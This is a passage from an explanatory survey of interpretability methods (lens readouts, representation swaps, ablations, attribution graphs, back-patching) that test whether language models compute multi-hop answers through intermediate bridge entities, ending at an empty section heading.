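Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known hidden step. They counted a step as found if its word appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens worst. On multi-hop questions, the J-lens did only modestly better than the logit lens. Its larger gains came on other tasks, such as planned rhymes and the order of arithmetic operations. The logit lens may therefore be nearly as good for the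 spider question, at least in later layers.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the lens is meant to find intermediate concepts and not the output.

### How well does the J-lens hold up elsewhere?

Gurnee and colleagues studied large Claude models. Anthropic also published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

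A forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports the opposite for a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed this. This result alone is compatible with the Claude study, where the J-lens was also poor at predicting the output. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a second measure, where it should do better according to its theory. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models have as rich a set of readable concepts.

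Even in large models, the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives 38–92% of the model's depth as the most informative range for Sonnet 4.5. The early layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain some that J misses because a single matrix approximates so many remaining layers poorly. The lens cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to improve the approximation by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian separately for each cluster and combining the eight matrices.

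Averaging over later positions also affects what a readout means. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the readout as an expectation about upcoming output, concentrated on the near future and on a few concepts. "Spider" might therefore appear because the model is about to mention spiders in its next sentence, whether or not it needs that concept to produce the number.

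A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. We would expect a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" from a model that has looked up how many legs a spider has, but the readout doesn't show that eight is the number of legs or that the legs are the spider's.

### Names of more than one token

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all score single tokens, but many bridge entities have names that span several tokens. Yang and colleagues scored only the first token of each name, so Stevie Wonder and Stevie Nicks would get the same score if both names begin with the same token. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which reads bridge entities in language-model agents that give in to a majority, uses the first token of every content word in the name and takes the best rank among them. It leaves out words such as "University" and "Republic", as well as tokens that two entities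 in the same question share. This recovers entities whose first word is uninformative, but scoring more tokens also raises the chance that one of them ranks high by accident.

When the hidden step was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens, which has one vector for each of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot in general.

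On 126 multi-hop prompts whose hidden concepts had one to four tokens, the J-lens found single-token concepts well but got sharply worse as the names grew longer, whereas the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, the template lens needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, and a few words turn up in many of its readouts where they make no sense. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes shows the final answer instead of the hidden concept.

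A name missing from the readout is weak evidence that the model failed to identify the entity. In Hochman and colleagues' experiments, models recalled facts about people even though a decoder usually could not find their full names in the activations. Readouts can miss even a single-token concept while the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, although the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked it how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readouts.

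### A readable concept need not be a used one

The opposite case, in which a word is readable but the model doesn't rely on it, matters more for the spider question. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. The researchers then swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained in fluent Spanish, so the model evidently did not rely on that representation to write it.

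"Spider" could be readable in the same way. A model might identify the animal whenever a text describes one, but still get "8" from a direct association between webs and eight legs. The lens would show "spider" whether or not the model used it to get the answer. The only way to find out is to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

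## How can it be shown that the model uses the intermediate fact?

To test whether a model gets from "spins webs" to "8" by way of a spider, researchers can leave the prompt unchanged but replace the model's representation of a spider with that of an ant partway through the layers. The remaining layers then run as usual. If they use the representation to determine the number of legs, the answer should change to 6. If they get the number directly from the mention of webs, the answer should still be 8.

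The replacement has to imply a different answer. A scorpion also has eight legs, so with a scorpion as the replacement, the model would answer 8 whether or not it used the representation. The model's wrong answer should also be the inserted animal's number of legs. Almost any large disturbance makes a model fail, but there is no particular reason to expect that number unless the model uses the inserted animal.

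### From spider to ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the vectors of the Jacobian lens, each of which is a direction that on average makes the model more likely to say a particular token. Let v_s be the vector for "spider" and v_a the vector for "ant" at some layer. An activation h then consists of a certain amount of each, plus a rest that is perpendicular to both:

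h = c_s · v_s + c_a · v_a + rest

If V is the matrix with the two vectors as its columns, the two amounts are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap exchanges the amounts, an operation written σ, and leaves the rest unchanged:

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

In an invented example with three coordinates, the spider vector v_s is (1, 0, 0) and the ant vector v_a is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two overlap, as the vectors for two small animals might. The activation h = (3.3, 0.4, 2) contains 3 units of spider and 0.5 units of ant, and the 2 in the third coordinate belongs to neither. Swapping the amounts of spider and ant gives (2.3, 2.4, 2). The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors overlap. Projecting h onto v_a would give 2.3 units of ant instead of 0.5, because 1.8 of the 2.3 comes from the spider component.

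With two vectors, the formula can also be written as

h_patched = h + (c_s − c_a)(v_a − v_s)

so the size of the change depends on how much more active the spider is than the ant. An activation with little of either concept hardly changes at all.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token position, and the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6". This is the expected result if the model looks up the number of legs from the animal. But six is also a common number of legs among small animals, so a model disrupted by the swap might have output "6" by chance.

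They therefore repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts with known bridge entities, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as a success only if the answer implied by the new bridge became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Fallback answers that happen to match the expected ones can't explain these rates, because the expected answer changes with every replacement.

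### Could the replacement bring its own answer?

A swap could succeed for the wrong reason if the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap part of the "8" vector for part of the "6" vector, and the answer could change even if no later layer looked up the number of legs.

Neel Nanda discusses a subtler version in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. His example is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might never go from France to Paris. It might recognise from "champagne" that the answer has to do with France in some general way, recognise separately that the prompt asks for a capital, and add the two:

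v_Paris ≈ v_French + v_capital

v_France ≈ v_French + v_country

Swapping France for China would then replace the general Frenchness with Chineseness, which would combine with v_capital to produce "Beijing". The swap would succeed even though the model had worked out two things in parallel and never used one to find the other.

We can distinguish the two explanations by swapping the country or the capital at different layers. If France and Paris matter only through something they share, swapping Paris for Beijing should work in the same layers as swapping France for China. If the model looks up the capital from the country, the country swap has to happen before the lookup, and the capital swap should work only after it. Gurnee and colleagues tried both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Among the successful trials, swapping the intermediate entity took effect earlier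 than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

Nanda considers this good evidence against both versions of the objection. But in his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the bridge swap and the answer swap worked about equally well for some of the prompts he looked at. A median also does not rule out exceptions, so the parallel explanation may still be right for some prompts even if it is wrong for most.

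Another experiment makes it less likely that the swapped-in vector simply contains the answer, though its prompts name the country directly. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and applied the same France-to-China swap to each. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. A vector that contained one fixed answer could not produce all three. The vector for "China" might contain all three answers, but the model would still have to select the one that fits the prompt.

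Over 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Success ranged from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for numbers. A second hop requires a representation that later layers can use for many different lookups, and Claude seems to have one for countries.

### Which part of the representation does the work?

The J-lens only finds directions that correspond to words. The model may also represent a bridge entity in other ways, which might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the bridge entities of 90 two-hop prompts, using the difference between averages described in the previous section. They then split each probe into a verbalisable component, which was a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The verbalisable component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

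They ran the swap along each part separately. The table gives the share of trials in which the answer changed to the one the new bridge implies.

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| Verbalisable component of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalisable component held fixed | 6% |

The last row controls for an indirect effect. If the remainder now represents France instead of China, a later layer may detect France and write it back into the activation in verbalisable form. To prevent this, the researchers held the verbalisable coordinates of the original bridge at their values from the undisturbed run. Success then fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence seems to have passed through the verbalisable component.

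The 6% may be somewhat too low, since holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original bridge active, which may override the new one. But even when those coordinates were not held fixed, the remainder did less than half as well as the much smaller verbalisable component. A probe may therefore detect a bridge entity very reliably from directions that have little influence on the answer.

### Is the bridge sufficient, or also necessary?

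A successful swap shows that the representation of an ant is enough to make the model answer 6 in this context, but not that the model needs its representation of a spider to answer 8. To test that, researchers have to remove the spider representation without replacing it, which they call ablation.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a direct association between webs and eight adds 2 points to the score for "8", and a lookup from the bridge entity adds 5 points to whichever number fits the animal. These scores are invented:

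| Intervention | Score for 8 | Score for 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Spider removed | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Spider replaced by ant | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Removing the bridge, "spider," leaves the answer unchanged, so the model doesn't need it to answer this question correctly. Replacing the bridge changes the answer, because the model does use it when it is there, and it outweighs the direct association. A researcher who ran only the ablation would conclude that the bridge plays no part, and one who ran only the swap might overlook the direct association.

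In *Memory Injections* (2023), an early intervention study, Sakarvadia and colleagues tested GPT-2 models that did poorly on prompts describing an entity instead of naming it. During the forward pass, they added a vector for the missing bridge entity to the output of an attention layer, without removing anything. This often made the right answer more probable, which suggests that the model could complete the second hop once it had the bridge entity, and that it had failed at the first. The result doesn't show how the model reaches the answers it gets right without help. The added vector might also raise the scores of words associated with the entity, whatever the question.

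Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model needs its most active J-lens directions to answer two-hop prompts. They removed the ten most active directions at each token position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply delete the answer. With the widest band, accuracy fell from almost perfect to near zero.

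The ablation barely affected the model's ability to classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence is grammatical or extract an answer from a given passage. The model could therefore still find an answer in a text after losing the ability to put one together from memory. On mathematical word problems, the ablation did far less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

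The ablation is too broad to prove that the model needs the bridge entity in particular. The ten directions removed at each position can include the relation, the topic and other information as well as the spider. Performance also fell sharply on TriviaQA, where many quiz questions don't require a chain of two facts. Some of the loss on two-hop prompts may therefore come from worse recall of single facts.

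A narrower ablation shows that the same representation can be necessary for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 descriptions that each implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They removed only the vector for the implied concept, here "France", in the earlier part of the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful readouts. The model could still say which country the sentence described. But when asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. The model evidently used the early representation to avoid naming the implied country.

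### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

To run a swap, researchers must first guess the bridge entity. Attribution graphs instead start from the answer and trace which internal components contributed to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model released in October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, so the bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin.

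Because features overlap across the neurons of an MLP, the method builds a replacement model that swaps the MLPs for transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates an MLP's output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. The graph also contains error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

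Researchers then run the prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. This makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. For two features at the same position, the contribution of feature A to the input of a later feature B is

contribution(A → B) = a_A · (d_A · e_B)

where a_A is how active A is, d_A is its decoder vector and e_B is the encoder vector of B. If the features are at different positions, the calculation also includes the attention heads that carry information between them.

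Suppose three features contribute to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an overlap (the product d_A · e_B) of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for capitals has an activation of 3 and the same overlap, so it contributes 1.5. The Dallas feature has an activation of 5 but an overlap of 0.1, so it contributes 0.5. In this invented example, half of the input comes from the Texas feature and an eighth comes directly from the Dallas feature.

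The real graph had the same general form. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct edge from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore used both the two-hop route and a shortcut on the same prompt, whereas an accuracy test would have to count the answer as one or the other.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model and observing its output. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. As in the spider example, this result shows that the model was using the state and that the state could override the shortcut.

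To make a graph of this kind, a person has to decide what each feature means and group related ones, which can take even an experienced analyst around two hours for a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tried a less laborious version whose nodes are J-lens vectors, which already come labelled with a word and don't require training transcoders. But most of the influence on the output flowed through nodes without labels, so the graph covers only the part of the computation that can be labelled with the lens.

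They used this version on an arithmetic prompt, (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, which has two intermediate results, 21 and 42. When they swapped 42 for 63, Sonnet 4.5 answered 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it answered 133, which is 63 · 2 + 7. In each case, the model applied the steps that remained after the swapped result. If the swap had merely pushed a particular number towards the output, inserting 63 should have had the same effect both times. The graph also contained a node for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 · 3 + 7. This example involves calculation rather than recall of facts, but it rules out the possibility that the swap itself supplied the answer more clearly than the spider example does.

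### When a swap fails

In Sonnet 4.5, 30% of the swaps on the 50 two-hop prompts failed. The model may have answered some of those questions without the bridge entity, just as it kept writing Spanish after the swap from "Spanish" to "French". But a swap can also fail when the model does use the bridge.

One reason a swap can fail to change the top answer is that the model has a parallel route to the original one. If the direct association in the table above added 6 points instead of 2, the swap would leave "8" ahead by 6 to 5, even though the bridge contributed just as much as before. The probability of "6" would still have risen a great deal, but anyone who looked only at the top answer would miss this. In the test with 192 swaps, the top answer after a failed swap was typically still the original one, but the expected new answer often appeared further down the list. Doubling the strength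 of the swap increased the number of successes from 76 to 101. However, stronger interventions are riskier because they can push activations into ranges that never occur in normal use.

Later layers may also undo the swap. The prompt still describes an animal that spins webs, so a later layer could identify the spider again. If only the verbalisable component is swapped, later layers might also rebuild the old bridge from the remainder, as they appear to have done with the new bridge in the split-probe experiment. Applying the swap at every position and in many layers makes such compensation harder but may not prevent it entirely. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found for single facts raise the same difficulty.

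Finally, the swap may use a poor direction. J-lens vectors approximate the model's representation of a concept, and Nanda expects their errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an inexact vector removes only part of the concept and disturbs other things. On all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors.

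A swap can miss the intermediate fact when it is a name that spans several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, did not change the answer. The template lens has a vector for each whole name, and the same swap with those vectors changed the answer to "German". The reverse swap on a prompt about Beethoven produced "Russian". The model had been using the composer, but the first swap missed his representation.

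In the test with 192 swaps, failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly active in the lens before the intervention. This fits the formula, since a small difference between c_s and c_a produces only a small change, but the formula does not explain why the concept was weak. For the numbers, where all 48 swaps failed at normal strength, Gurnee and colleagues consider two possibilities. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the representations that the lens can detect, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the vectors for the number words. The same question remains open for the arithmetic prompt, where swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, although the model must have used both to get 21.

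If the swap from spider to ant fails on the prompt about webs, trying it on a one-hop prompt could help narrow down why. If it works on "The number of legs on a spider is", the vectors can control the lookup at least when the prompt names the animal, so a parallel route or compensation in the prompt about webs becomes more likely. If it fails there too, the vectors themselves are the first thing to suspect.

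## Are the hops computed in order through the layers?

A person who works out the spider question on paper first writes "spider" and then "eight". Many researchers have assumed that a model does the same across its layers, so that earlier layers identify the spider and later ones look up its legs. Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis. For a question with k hops, it states that

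eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1.

Here e₀ is the entity named in the question, e_k is the answer, and the entities in between are the bridges. A subset of the model's layers carries out each step Fᵢ. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so its layers have to come after the previous step's layers.

The claim that hops are computed in order through the layers is stronger than the claim that the model uses the bridge entity. A model could use the bridge entity "spider" and still get part of its support for "eight" from another route that starts just as early. If the hops are computed in order, readouts should show the bridge entities in the order of the hops, with the answer last. Replacing a bridge entity should change the answer only in layers before the next lookup. A model that identifies the bridge entity too late should do better if it can run its early layers again.

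### Two hops in six open models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested these predictions on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then sampled 172 to 656 questions per model from those where it answered both the first hop and the whole question correctly.

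They used Patchscopes, which has a model put one of its own activations into words. They applied it at the last token of "Imagine", where the description of Lennon ends, and at the final "is". The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
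| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared at the song title well before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt. The middle column fits this order less well, because in three of the four LLaMA models the answer was readable at "is" before the bridge was. The computation could still be sequential if the model looks up Lennon's wife at the song title and passes on only the result. The averages also cover different questions, because the decoder often found one entity but not the other. In LLaMA 3 8B, it found the bridge at the title for 46% of the correctly answered questions and the answer at "is" for 74%, so this comparison cannot show the order for more than half of the questions.

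Biran and colleagues tested whether information travels from the song title to the final position by blocking attention between the two, seven neighbouring layers at a time. They also used two kinds of readout at the final position, and counted a transfer if any of the three methods gave a positive result. By this criterion, they found a transfer for 78–97% of the correct answers, mostly in the middle layers. Losing the answer when attention is blocked shows only that the model needed some information from the title, which could be about the song rather than the singer.

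### Sending late activations back

A model may identify Lennon too late to use the early MLPs that add facts about him. Biran and colleagues use back-patching to give it another chance. They save the vector at one position from a later layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The forward pass then continues as usual.

Back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the multi-hop questions that a model got wrong although it answered both single hops correctly. The rate depended on the model and position. It was highest, at 66%, for Pythia 6.9B at the song title. LLaMA 3 8B reached 39% at the song title and 47% at the final token.

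In these percentages, a question counts as repaired if any combination of source layer and target layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations for each position. If each combination independently had a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 39% of the questions. With a 0.2% chance, at least one would succeed for 63%. Chance probably contributes less than this calculation suggests, because moves between neighbouring layers have similar effects and so the combinations are not independent. But a disturbed model asked for a currency will probably still name a currency, and "euro" is often right, so accidental right answers are more likely than they would be if the model picked words at random.

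The main text gives no chance rate, such as how often the right answer appears after inserting a vector from an unrelated question. The 66% is therefore best read as a ceiling, reached only by someone who already knows the best layers for each question. Biran and colleagues also speak of potential and say that back-patching is not yet practical because only some of the moves work. They report that it left 100% of the originally correct answers intact, but the same criterion makes this almost inevitable, because moving a vector back by one layer changes very little.

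In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful moves at the song title mostly took vectors from the lower layers, where the bridge tends to appear. Those at the final token mostly took vectors from the upper layers and put them into lower ones. There is no obvious reason why accidental successes would differ between the two positions in this way, so some of the repairs are probably real.

The evidence for a second prediction about failures is mixed. If models fail because they identify the bridge too late, the bridge should appear in later layers on failed questions than on successful ones. It did in four models, including LLaMA 3 8B, where the average was layer 11.9 on failed questions and 8.9 on successful ones. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

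### Answers that stop at the bridge

The order of the words affects what a model can compute at each position. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song, so the vector at "Imagine" can depend on all three. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses the opposite order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". There, the vector at "mother" cannot depend on "spouse", because "spouse" comes later.

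They examined 568 questions of this form in Llama 2 7B, all about chains of three people, and recorded which of three candidates the model ranked first. It was the right answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria) in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation (Constanze, Mozart's own wife) in 5.3%. In most errors, then, the top-ranked candidate was the correct result of the first hop.

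To find out why, Yu and colleagues traced the positions and layers of the neurons that raised the predicted word's score. For single facts, they found four stages. First, MLPs in layers 7–20 add features of the person at the name, and attention extracts them. Then, at the relation and the last token, MLPs in layers 20–31 combine these features with the relation, and attention and MLPs extract the answer. The vector at "mother" is the same as in the shorter prompt "Mozart's mother is", so in the upper layers it already favours "Maria".

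In the wrong answers, the final position picked up this information at around layer 28. By then the model had passed the layers that add features of Maria. It could still use what the last few layers store about her husband, which raised the score of "Leopold" but raised the score of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only in part with Biran and colleagues. The second lookup does begin late, but it fails because the bridge scores higher than the answer, not because the late layers lack information about the second fact.

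Their remedy, back attention, gives an early layer access to later ones. The model first runs normally. It then runs again with an additional attention step, in which the early layer computes what it is looking for and searches the activations that later layers produced in the first run:

B = softmax(h_early W_Q · (h_late W_K)ᵀ / √d) · h_late W_V · W_O

The four W matrices are new and have to be trained, and d is the size of the vectors being compared. In the trained version, on the Mozart question, layer 6 at the final position attended to layers 27–30 at "mother", where the analysis had located the bridge.

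Back-patching selects the best layers separately for each question, using the right answer as a guide, while back attention has to learn one rule for all questions. With back attention, accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. But these figures compare a fine-tuned model with one that was not fine-tuned, so part of the gain may come from training on this type of question.

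An experiment on sums of three numbers comes closer to isolating the effect of depth. Yu and colleagues trained back attention separately at each layer of the original LLaMA 7B, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Accuracy was 67.1% without back attention. With it, accuracy peaked at 93.2% when layer 6 received the late activations, then declined steadily as the receiving layer moved up. Each version was fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the decline. A higher receiving layer has fewer layers left to use the information, but it also has fewer later layers to draw on.

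### Three results in order

The clearest example of steps appearing in sequence is the calculation (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, which has intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes when each number appears in Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers read the activations at the final token with the Jacobian lens, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. None of the three numbers (21, 42 and 49) appeared in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose in the ranking together until around layer 71, where they separated. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the numbers mattered for the computation at these same depths.

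A smaller example in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same order. The model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

In the longer sum, 49 began rising in the ranking before 21 reached the top. The model may have raised many numbers at once because the context called for one, or it may have started computing a rough estimate of the result in parallel with the exact steps. In either case, a number's arrival at the top of the ranking does not mark when the model begins to represent it.

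Arithmetic is also a favourable case for the hypothesis. Hardly any text contains this exact sum, so the model has little chance to learn a direct association between the prompt and 49. Such associations are common for facts. All three results in the sum are also at one token position, whereas in the question about "Imagine" information has to move between positions.

### When the answer appears first

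Liu and colleagues looked for the same order in longer chains of facts. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops and annotated bridge entities, and followed Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes procedure on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average layer at which an entity first became readable, using only questions for which a model got the full question and each hop right.

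| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the first bridge, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token, the entities appeared in exactly the reverse order of the hops, with the answer at layer 4.24, the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. A model that computed each entity from the one before it could produce this order at a single position only if it did the earlier steps elsewhere. The other five rows of the table show no inversion.

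Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions and found that, in Llama 3, the answer appeared strictly earlier than the first bridge on 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions. Their statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is therefore true only of the averages. The percentages exclude questions where the decoder missed either entity, and the four-hop figure is based on 116 of the 275 correctly answered questions.

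### Could noise put the answer first?

The inversion occurs in early layers, where Patchscopes is least reliable. When an activation contains little that the model can put into words, the model may generate unrelated text, which often names well-known places. Liu and colleagues point out that such a name can match an entity in the question by chance.

These accidents matter more because the measurement records the first layer at which a name appears. Suppose a country really becomes readable at layer 12, but each earlier layer has a 5% chance of producing its name by accident. The chance of at least one false hit over layers 1 to 11 is 43%, and any false hit makes the country seem to appear too early. For a little-known author whose name comes up by accident only 0.2% of the time, the chance is 2%. If answers to four-hop questions tend to be better known than the first bridges, noise alone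 could reverse the averages. Back-patching has a similar problem, since one success among many attempts is enough there too, but here the error works against the sequential hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the noise by keeping only the 10% of generated texts that were most similar to the question. They did this once across all questions and once for each question separately. In Llama 3 on four hops, the inversion survived both filters but became smaller:

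| Outputs used | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.61 | 4.24 | 1.37 |
| Most similar 10% overall | 5.93 | 5.76 | 0.17 |
| Most similar 10% per question | 5.88 | 5.10 | 0.78 |

Some of the early readings look like noise. Without a filter, the answer to a four-hop question also seemed to appear at the subject token at layer 4.64, but the overall filter moved that reading to layer 10.26. The reading at the last token moved by only about a layer and a half, so it is more robust, but a difference of 0.17 layers is too small to be strong evidence.

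Filtering by similarity to the question is also imperfect. If a question asks for the capital of a country, a random sentence about a capital may pass the filter. A better control would be to decode activations from unrelated questions and count how often the same answer appears at each layer.

### Recall and extract

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending the account of single-fact recall in which early MLPs add attributes and later attention selects one. In their version, recall works in two directions. Vertical recall happens at a single token, where successive layers add facts about the entity. Horizontal recall happens as the model moves along the text. By the last token, the whole prompt may suggest an answer before the model has worked out the bridges. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer from everything that has accumulated.

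They express this as a sum over routes π from the question x to the answer:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(answer | π, x)

A model can answer a multi-hop question hop by hop or recall the answer directly. The chance that the hop-by-hop route succeeds is the product of the chances for each hop. In an invented example, a model goes hop by hop 80% of the time and uses direct recall 20% of the time, and direct recall is right half the time. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, direct recall accounts for 13% of right answers on two-hop questions and 16% on four-hop questions. If each hop succeeds 70% of the time, the shares are 20% and 34%. Direct recall should therefore account for a larger share of right answers in weaker models and on longer chains.

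To test this, Liu and colleagues reversed the logic of causal tracing. They left the prompt intact and replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run in which noise had disturbed the subject. The effect is the resulting loss of probability for the right answer:

effect = P(clean) − P(patched)

In GPT-J, disturbing early activations at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the subject token, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

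The two parts of the argument therefore rest on different models. Llama 3 has the inversion between the answer and the first bridge, but its early activations at the last token have little effect on the output. The early answer in Llama 3 may be readable without contributing much to the output, just as "Spanish" was readable while a model continued a Spanish text without relying on it. In GPT-J, which lacks the inversion, the early activations at the last token clearly affect the output, but the test doesn't show that this is because they contain the answer. They might contain information about the subject that the later hops need.

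The account is also hard to refute because it treats hop-by-hop computation as the most probable of many routes, which makes it compatible with readouts in either hop order or reverse order. Liu and colleagues themselves call their interpretation of the early signal hypothesis-driven.

### Answering after losing the first hop

More direct evidence against a strict sequence comes from Yao and colleagues' work on knowledge circuits, as cited by Liu and colleagues. Models still answered certain multi-hop questions correctly after first-hop knowledge was removed, which should be impossible if the second step could only start from the result of the first.

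One explanation is a direct association, like the edge from Dallas to Austin in the attribution graph. Another is that the model had a second copy of the first fact, in which case it may still have gone hop by hop. Knowledge circuits are poorly suited to telling these apart. Yao and colleagues remove connections one by one and keep only those whose loss noticeably hurts the prediction. If two routes can each supply the same fact, deleting the first barely changes the prediction, so the procedure drops it and keeps only the second. Disabling the first hop of this circuit in the full model would then leave the dropped route in place.

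Their results for single facts also raise the question of whether a model resolves a hop at a specific layer. The rank of the right answer improved sharply within a few layers in TinyLlama but gradually in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the layer at which the answer seems to appear therefore depends heavily on the rank chosen as the cutoff.

### Where the findings conflict

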